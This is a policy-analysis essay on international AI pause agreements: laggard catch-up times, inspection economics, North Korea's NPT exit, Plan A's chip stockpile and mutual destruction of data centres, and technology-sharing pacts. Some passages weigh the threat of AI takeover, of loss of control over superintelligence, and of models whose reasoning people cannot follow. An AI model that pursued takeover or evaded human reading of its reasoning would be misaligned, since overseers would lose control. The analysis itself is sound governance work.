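A laggard can eventually reach a given level of AI capability even if the leader's advantage never shrinks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a simple model in which the same spending on computation buys better AI each year. In the model, the biggest spender stays ahead, but smaller spenders eventually reach every level it has passed.

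Nobody knows exactly which levels of AI capability are dangerous. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may recognise a dangerous level only after AI has passed it. Barnett also counts AI as catastrophically dangerous if it could do much of the research needed to build something worse, or if someone could modify it to do so. Such a system might look harmless when it first appeared.

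### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Suppose a laggard has 1/D of the leader's resources, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The laggard can afford what the leader could afford at the start after

t = ln D / ln g

years. For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold disadvantage closes in 1.8 years. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test dropped from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months.

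The fall is fastest when AI first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A hundredfold disadvantage would close in 13 months at the first rate and in three years at the second. A state that still couldn't afford a capability two years after it first appeared would therefore wait longer than the average suggests.

These are prices for using AI, not for training it. They matter to a state that has downloaded or stolen a model, though cost may be a minor obstacle for such a state anyway. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A state that must train its own model depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, which is much less certain.

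The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which the computation needed for a given performance fell two- to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold. Some older estimates leave out post-training, the source of much recent progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tries to include it and gives a best guess of tenfold a year.

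MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at how fast others can repeat what a leader has done, which is the relevant question for a danger threshold. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less computation than any before them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year by the median and about 60-fold by a weighted average. Estimates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither figure is firm. MIRI's overall judgement is 20-fold a year.

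Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the computation needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge fell 50-fold in just over two years. But at the frontier, the amount of computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. A state short of chips would therefore struggle to stay at the frontier, but could reach a fixed level of performance some years after the leader.

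| Estimate | Yearly fall in training computation | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | At least 6-fold | At most 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (range 2 to 200) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |

The formula above gives the times in the last column, and the ranges are 80 percent intervals. Even the slowest rate closes the gap in less than seven years.

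If a dangerous capability first takes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Farland, the invented state with 100 chips, would need 79 years to complete it. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, and Farland could finish the run in 290 days. If they improve threefold a year, Farland would have to wait a little over four years before a 290-day run was enough. Better hardware would shorten the wait to about three years if Farland could keep replacing its chips, since according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year.

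The limit would also have to keep falling. After two years of tenfold yearly improvement, MIRI's draft would need a ceiling of 10²² FLOP, a scale it now allows without approval, to hold members at the same capability. Under the draft, the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the governing council objected. But lower thresholds would require inspecting ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks limits on computation would become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

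### Whether costs would keep falling during a halt

All these rates come from years when the leading companies were racing, and a halt would probably slow them. One reason is that models trained with little computation often learn from models trained with much more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes savings from distillation and from training data written by stronger models. These savings can be large. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of the ability of the model it was distilled from and took 3 percent of the computation to train.

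Some methods also save more computation at larger scales. In an experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from building larger models with existing methods. A cap on training would stop that part, and a laggard with few chips could not restart it by leaving the agreement.

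The agreement's limits on research would slow progress further. MIRI expects that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to offset the members' advantage in chips. But Scher and colleagues warn that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

How much a halt helps depends on whether AI becomes dangerous below or above the permitted frontier. If below, the leader already has dangerous models, and a laggard can copy, download or steal them. If above, there is no dangerous model to copy, so the laggard has to develop one through its own research, which can take years if it has few chips.

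### How far defences would help

The leaders have had a head start on dangers below the permitted frontier. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to be the first to encounter most dangerous abilities, because these usually require high performance. The developers can then use their stronger models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone with a weaker model exploits them. They can also run many more copies of their models.

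Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Governments could use this time to secure power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues likewise recommend reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because controlling who develops it gets harder as the number of developers grows.

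The leaders have probably passed several of these thresholds already. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. Under MIRI's limits, a laggard that left to gain the same abilities could do serious harm, but it could not dominate defenders who had had those abilities for years and had far more chips.

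This defence is weakest where attacking is much easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model of proteins may not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. A vaccine also needs trials and factories, however quickly AI designs it. Some biological tools need so little computation to train that a training limit hardly restricts them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval.

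A better model also stops being an advantage once a task has little room for improvement. If last year's AI already finds nearly every weakness in a piece of software, the leader's newer model can find few more, though running more copies would still help the leader search faster. The buffer can also be too short, since open models are only months behind in cybersecurity, while replacing the old software in a power grid can take years. Toner accepts that very fast progress could leave too little time for any such preparations.

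The agreement could even weaken the defenders. While the leader obeys the limit, it cannot train better models for defence, but the state that left keeps improving its models. The leader may then have to resume development to protect itself, or obtain an exception for defensive work that the other members trust.

The other states also couldn't reliably undo a crossing by forcing the laggard back into the agreement. A model is a file that anyone with access can copy (the largest open models are about one terabyte), and Barnett knows of no way to prove that a state has deleted every copy. A state could leave, train a dangerous model, give in to sanctions and rejoin with the model still hidden. Sanctions can therefore deter a crossing or interrupt the work leading up to it, but they are much less useful afterwards.

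### Superintelligence

MIRI holds that one reckless project could undo every member's restraint. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so nobody has been able to test a defence against it. Toner leaves loss of control out of the case for adaptation because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

If that is right, the usual response to an exit adds to the danger. A leader that restarts to stay ahead may build the AI that both sides fear, and do so sooner than the laggard would. At Gan's speeds, the leader could reach in ten months a level that would take the baseline laggard three years. The remaining members would then do better to stop the laggard than to race it.

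In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage rivals' attempts to build superintelligence. A rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control of a superintelligence and use it to rule everyone, so other states have reason to attack the project. The methods range from covertly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such threats could deter states from attempting to build superintelligence, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Other states would have to find the project in time, which gets harder as the computing cluster needed for it shrinks.

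The leader is in a better position if superintelligence can be controlled. It might learn how to build one safely through years of safety research during a halt, and it could then restart first and use its own system to contain a reckless laggard. MIRI and its critics disagree about how likely this is, and the likelihood largely determines how much the other states should worry if a state that is far behind leaves the agreement.

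A weak laggard would need a long time to build superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that doing so initially took 10²⁸ FLOP. Farland's chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, about one 8,000th of that. The gap would close in about eight years if better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, and in about four if they cut it to a tenth. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Controls on chips would cover only part of that time, and the limits on research would have to cover the rest.

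Research done by AI could shorten the wait. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI is quick enough both to take over research tasks and to get more work out of each chip. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations based on recent progress, and most of the uncertainty that Tadepalli could trace to an input came from the speed of efficiency gains. Neither condition depends on how many chips a state has, so in principle even a small laggard could set off such an acceleration, though from a slower start. But the model leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training, which a small laggard lacks.

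### North Korea

North Korea gained a good deal by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it was far behind the leading nuclear states. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that period in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, 61 years after the first American test. The explosion was equivalent to less than a thousand tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 for the Hiroshima bomb.

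By 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, the last probably more than a hundred times as powerful as the first. It had also flown missiles that could reach the United States. Outside analysts estimate that it has about fifty warheads. The United States and Russia each have thousands, so North Korea never came close to nuclear superiority.

North Korea did gain leverage from its nuclear weapons. Other governments sent it fuel oil in 2007 and 2008 in return for disabling a reactor, and an American president met its leader in 2018 and 2019. The gain in security is harder to measure, because North Korean artillery could already shell Seoul before the country's first nuclear test in 2006, and the United States had refrained from attacking then too. But nuclear weapons made an invasion far more dangerous, and North Korea's government has often pointed to Libya, which gave up its nuclear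 programme in 2003 and whose ruler was overthrown in 2011 by rebels with Western air support.

MIRI cites the severe sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how the world can treat states that seek dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging example because the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had almost four years to act between its withdrawal and its first nuclear test, and sanctions made its weapons costly without preventing them. The treaty nonetheless survived the test, and neighbouring Japan and South Korea stayed in it.

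A small nuclear arsenal deters a country with a much larger one because a single warhead can destroy a city. If North Korea fired ten missiles at the United States, and American defences had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 65 percent chance that at least one got through. The United States could try to destroy the missiles before they were launched, but even with its larger arsenal it could not be sure of finding every mobile launcher.

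Second-rate AI may not deter in the way nuclear weapons do, because the damage it can do often depends on the other side's weaknesses. A cyberattack works only until the defender repairs the flaw it uses, and a defender with better AI may find the flaw first. Cyberattacks are also harder to use as a threat, because demonstrating one shows the victim what to fix, while a nuclear test proves that a bomb works without making the next one less effective. The data centres needed to train a new model are large, fixed targets, although a finished model is easier to hide than a warhead.

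A biological weapon developed with AI would be more like North Korea's bomb, since having a superior model might not protect the victims. But a government that threatened to release a contagious disease would also be threatening its own population, unless it had a vaccine that others lacked, so the threat might be less believable than a nuclear one. The disease would still be just as deadly if it escaped by accident or terrorists obtained it.

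## How time and compensation change which party is tempted

The break-even chances and catch-up times given so far describe an agreement on the day it starts. The parties' positions shift afterwards, because chips accumulate while everyone holds back and because a lagging state may insist on catching up as a condition of staying.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

In Gan's model, both states' stocks of chips keep doubling every six months during a pause, while the gap between their AI capabilities stays the same. A laggard that breaks out later therefore has more chips and reaches the leader's level in less time, though the leader could also advance faster.

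| Time since the pause began | Laggard's catch-up time | Leader's time to cover what would first have taken 12 months | Leader's time to go from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 1 year | 8.6 months | 7.0 months | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 5.7 months | 3.9 months | 6.5 months |

The leader's times fall by more than the laggard's because extra chips speed up research but not copying. The leader relies entirely on its own research, while the baseline laggard gets about four fifths of its early progress from copying. A laggard that copied nothing would also gain more from waiting. After two years, its catch-up time would be 28 percent of its starting value, compared with 48 percent for the baseline laggard.

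The same growth makes an open exit more promising for a laggard. Suppose the leader needs four months to restart. With later dates put into Gan's equations, a laggard that leaves on the first day closes 44 percent of the gap before the leader restarts, and one that leaves after two years closes 72 percent. The payoffs are the same on both dates, so the laggard needs the same chance of success to break even, but its actual chance is higher after two years.

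### When inspections cost too much

Gan uses the shrinking catch-up time to estimate how long an agreement can last. The estimate concerns secret violations, but it also suggests why a state might leave openly without hoping to win anything.

Inspectors have to find a violation before it succeeds. If they would make m findings a month on average, their chance of making at least one in w months is

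1 − e^(−mw)

With the baseline payoffs, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a violator, so m × w has to be at least 0.383. At the start of the pause, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up, so inspectors who would average one finding every 31 months are enough to deter it. Two years later, the laggard needs only 5.7 months, so inspectors would have to average one finding every 15 months.

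Better inspections cost more. Gan sets each state's cost at 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither state will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so both will pay for at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Inspections at that rate deter a violator only if it needs at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.9 months to succeed. The laggard's catch-up time drops below this critical window in month 18.9. By month 24, each state gets 0.7 from cooperating after paying for adequate inspections, compared with 1.0 from an open race.

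From that date on, a state might leave simply because it would rather race than keep paying or trust a rival it can no longer afford to inspect properly. The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which both states would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
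| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own violations also get faster | 12.4 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader expects 60 percent | 2.9 |
| Both states do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

The figure of 31.8 depends on the example's assumption of a 36-month pause. A violator that started later than that could not catch up before the planned restart. Under Gan's equations, if inspections cost half as much, the date would be about month 37 in a five-year pause like Plan A's, still well before the end.

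Unequal expectations shorten the agreement because it lasts only until the weaker state has an incentive to leave. A laggard that expects only 40 percent of the control gains less by cooperating, so it is harder to deter and will also pay less for inspections. Safety research lengthens the agreement, because each state has more to lose by breaking it if the pause makes AI safer for both.

These dates are illustrative, like the payoffs behind them, but the direction of change is more reliable. As long as chips accumulate and nobody uses them to advance, a fixed inspection standard gets weaker. Finding a violation after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but not a year later, when the laggard would need only 8.6 months to catch up. Members could tighten the standard each year, plan an earlier restart, or stop the chips from accumulating, which Plan A deliberately does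 not do.

### Plan A's growing stock

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) argues that this stock could make a broken deal more dangerous than no deal. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a takeoff driven by AI research about five times as fast. The takeoff would therefore be about 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal would last two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

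In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, so a 100-fold increase in chips would make research ten times as fast. A year of research would then take about five weeks, much less than the four months' notice that Finke recommends or the time governments have usually taken to answer a withdrawal.

Methods would accumulate as well. Under Plan A, companies publish new methods, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that left could use all the banned methods at once, including those it had not discovered itself.

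More states would also be able to try. According to Forethought, the United States starts with about 80 percent of the world's computing power, China with 8 percent and everyone else with 12, but by 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 percent. A state with a modest share of a vastly larger total could have enough computing power for a very fast takeoff. If the takeoff took two weeks and the other members needed a month to respond, the state would finish before they could act, whatever its rank among them. A government that suspected another of planning such an exit would have a strong reason to leave first.

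How much risk the stockpile adds depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Forethought points out that if a takeoff were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could add very little risk. If the risk were 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented a takeoff, the stockpile could add a great deal.

### Destroying the chips on both sides

Under Plan A, each side would hold the other's chips hostage. American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would run only while China kept sending encrypted messages telling them to continue. Chinese data centres would be in Canada on the same terms. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, describes the aim as making progress reversible,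 so that a failed deal would not leave behind the chips built under it. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for dominance, but their scheme uses vulnerabilities that already exist, while Plan A's members would have to create them.

The threat works only if the victim notices a violation and acts within days, or perhaps hours. A violator could tamper with the monitoring, disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and prepare troops to defend its data centres. Meanwhile it could keep copying its newest models and methods to a safe place. Once more than two states were capable of a takeoff, each would also have to trust others with its security. Forethought gives the example of European data centres, some within America's reach and some within China's. The United States could not destroy all of them without China's help.

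Forethought worries most that governments would not carry out the threat. Suppose the United States broke the deal. China could destroy the American data centres, knowing that it would lose its own, or it could keep them and race. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since a violator that kept them could soon build more data centres. That would destroy most of both countries' physical economies. Nuclear deterrence offers little reassurance here, because it relies on the fear of retaliation to stop governments from striking, and Plan A needs a government to strike despite knowing that the other will retaliate.

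China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing the United States. Each country keeps some chips in storage, safe from destruction, in proportion to what it had before the deal. After the destruction, the United States would have about ten times as much computing power as China, up from less than twice as much. Carrying out the punishment would therefore weaken China's relative position and strengthen that of the United States, which makes the threat weaker against the leader than against the laggard.

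As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would then cause an economic catastrophe. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable data centres create danger even before anyone breaks the deal. Unlike nuclear submarines, which deter because they can survive a first strike, data centres in Mongolia could be destroyed by one, so a government that feared losing them might use them, seize its rival's or attack first. Mongolia and Canada, as the host countries, would also have a say in the arrangement.

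*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, defends the growth in chips on the condition that states arrange in advance for the chips to be destroyed. It describes the collapse of the deal as a bigger and more neglected danger than secret projects. So the plan's defenders and Forethought largely agree on where the plan is weakest, but they disagree on whether governments can be made to go through with the destruction.

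### What would keep a laggard in

A laggard might leave simply because it does not accept its place in the agreement. Simon Goldstein and Salib expect China to object on these grounds, and they would answer with a threat to throttle trade.

With Gan's numbers, a laggard has no obvious reason to refuse a deal that freezes the gap. If it expects 30 percent of the control either way, the deal is worth 1.78 to it and a race only 0.52. To prefer a race, it would have to expect to do much better outside the deal than inside, and to fear the race less than Gan assumes. If a Chinese government expected half of the control in a race but only 30 percent in a frozen deal, and put each risk of catastrophe at a fifth of Gan's figure, both options would be worth 1.96 to it. A government that had been catching up for years might well hold those beliefs. It might also object to second place for reasons of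 status, which the formulas leave out.

The threat of losing trade deters exit by making it worse to be outside the deal. In the frozen deal, a laggard that expects 30 percent of the control needs a 47 percent chance that its exit will go unanswered before leaving is worthwhile. If leaving also meant losing trade worth 0.72, whether or not the exit succeeded, it would need a 74 percent chance. But a state that won full control might soon stop caring about trade sanctions, so the threat would deter it less. The threat could also backfire, as the oil embargo on Japan did.

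### A pact that shares other discoveries

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the leader compensates the laggard with technology. In its model, two states build up knowledge of ordinary AI, and at some unknown point one of them will make a transformative discovery that ends the race. In each period a state chooses whether to do research. Research costs 1 and may produce a discovery, but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The states split the benefit of knowledge they both have, and the leader keeps the full benefit of any discovery that only it has.

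Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the transformative discovery for itself. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

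The pact may hold only when the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one example, each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth −4. Both states keep the pact if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race, because it has a reasonable chance of winning. If it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it would probably win the race.

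The effect occurs only when the stakes are high. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader never would, because it has too little to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up research even without a pact, but if they are worth a great deal, no gap can prevent a race.

This pact restrains only the lagging state, while the leader goes on to win. Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse such a permanent second place, though the pact might suit a smaller state better. A mutual pause could also include technology sharing without requiring the lagging state to concede the race, but the leader would then be giving technology away without the promise of victory.

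Stafford and Trager find cases in which paying the laggard fails but sharing technology with it works. If the leader pays the laggard to stop its research and continues its own, the gap widens until the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would leave before that point, so the leader would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the agreement fails from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible.

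The objection is weaker under a mutual pause, because the leader does not extend its lead. The laggard's threat would even grow as it accumulated chips. In Gan's formulas, a payment worth 0.36 would raise the break-even chance from 47 to 60 percent for the laggard with 30 percent of the control. The leader could stop paying if the laggard left, but it could not take back knowledge it had shared.

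A sharing pact can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. In one extension of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. The pact holds in both for some parameter values, mainly when the transformative discovery is probably far off.

Stafford and Trager see the same bargain in the NPT. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and American intelligence had judged several of these countries capable of building a bomb within a decade. From 1967 the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. Dane Swango, whose history of the negotiations they cite, disagrees. He argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it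 ratified the treaty, and that it shared technology with some states outside it.

The help also made members more capable of leaving. Stafford and Trager quote a 2004 UN report which found that at least 40 countries had the industry and scientists to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the treaty's constraints fell away. They also cite studies that found states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb, although one also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

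### What levelling costs the leader

Plan A goes further than the NPT did, since the AI Futures Project wants the plan's public research to bring dozens of companies up to the frontier. A lagging state would then have little reason to complain of permanent second place, but the leader would give up much of what made the agreement attractive to it.

The same break-even formula can be applied to a deal that redistributes control, a kind of deal Gan does not consider. Suppose a race would still give the leader 70 percent of the control and the laggard 30 percent, while the deal gives the leader a smaller share. The other inputs stay at the baseline.

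| Leader's share under the deal | Leader's break-even chance | Laggard's break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None: staying is always better | 47% |
| 65% | 91% | 54% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 55% | 70% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 74% |

A leader that keeps its 70 percent has no reason to leave, but levelling lowers the value of cooperation to it from 3.22 to 2.5, while a race is still worth 1.48. The leader's break-even chance becomes (2.5 − 1.48) / (3.2 − 1.48), or 59 percent, and the laggard's rises from 47 to 74 percent, so the leader is now more tempted to leave than the laggard. With these numbers, if the deal gave the leader about 54 percent, both would need a 68 percent chance to break even, so a partial concession might hold better than either full equality or keeping the existing gap.

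The leader's advantage in a race would not last either. As the laggard gained chips and methods, a race would divide control more evenly, and once the split was equal, both states would need 68 percent. The leader is therefore most tempted to leave early on, after the deal has committed it to giving up its advantage but before it has done so. Its government would know that leaving becomes less rewarding the longer it waits.

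Meanwhile the laggard becomes a near-peer, so although it has less reason to leave than before, its exit would be far more dangerous. According to Forethought's figures, China goes from a tenth of America's computing power to more than half under Plan A. The leader could wait almost 28 months and still finish first against Evenland, which has equal models but a tenth of the chips. It could wait only eight months against a laggard with equal models and China's 2040 share, and less than two and a half months if both sides' chip stocks had also grown for two years at Gan's rate during a pause.

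Mutual destruction of chips would partly reverse this by restoring America's tenfold advantage in chips. That would protect the United States if China left, but it would also soften the consequences if the United States left. Suppose a race between the levelled states would be even, but destruction would restore the leader's 70 percent chance of winning. The leader would then need a 59 percent chance of success instead of 68 percent, unless the destruction reduced its payoff by about 0.5 or more. Losing most of its physical economy would surely reduce it that much, but that loss also means nobody can be confident that China would carry out the threat.

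Forethought fears that China could become dominant if the deal collapsed after such levelling, because China would have the leading methods, probably the leading chip technology, and more industry than the United States. But Forethought considers this objection far from decisive, and thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

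### Limiting chips or limiting methods

Plan A stops progress in methods and lets the number of chips grow. Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, with a ban on new data centres and chip factories while AI improves slowly through better methods. Members would use the improvements as they came, so a departing state would have no huge unused stock to switch on. A state that wanted many more chips would have to build factories, which takes years and is hard to hide.

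A limit on chips also treats the two parties differently. It preserves the leader's advantage in hardware, which gives the leader less reason to leave but could look to China like accepting second place. Sharing methods might partly compensate the laggard. It could then have models as good as the leader's, as Evenland does, while the leader's larger stock of chips would still give the leader a long time to respond to an exit.

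The drawback is reduced safety, because getting the same ability from fewer chips might require smaller models that reason in a form people cannot follow. With plenty of chips, developers can run very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read and check. Better methods are also easier to steal than data centres, and a secret project could use them on whatever chips it had. Forethought suggests tighter security, methods that only work at a large scale, and software so closely fitted to authorised chips that it runs badly on others.

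A milder option keeps the chips in place but limits what companies do with them. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes into making AI more capable from 64 to 19 percent and gives most of the rest to customers. Auditors check its reports. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a takeoff by about a year, and they intend that year to be used to negotiate something stronger. By Gan's square-root rule, cutting the share from 64 to 19 percent would still leave research at about 54 percent of its former speed. A state that left such an arrangement could reverse the cut immediately, since it would still have every chip.

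Forethought is unsure whether limiting chips is safer than limiting methods, but gives a reason to start with chips. Members who limited chips first could still build more data centres if slow progress through methods turned out to be unsafe, although that would take time. If they built the data centres first and then found they could not detect violations or destroy chips quickly enough, they would have to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world, and its owners would fight to keep it.
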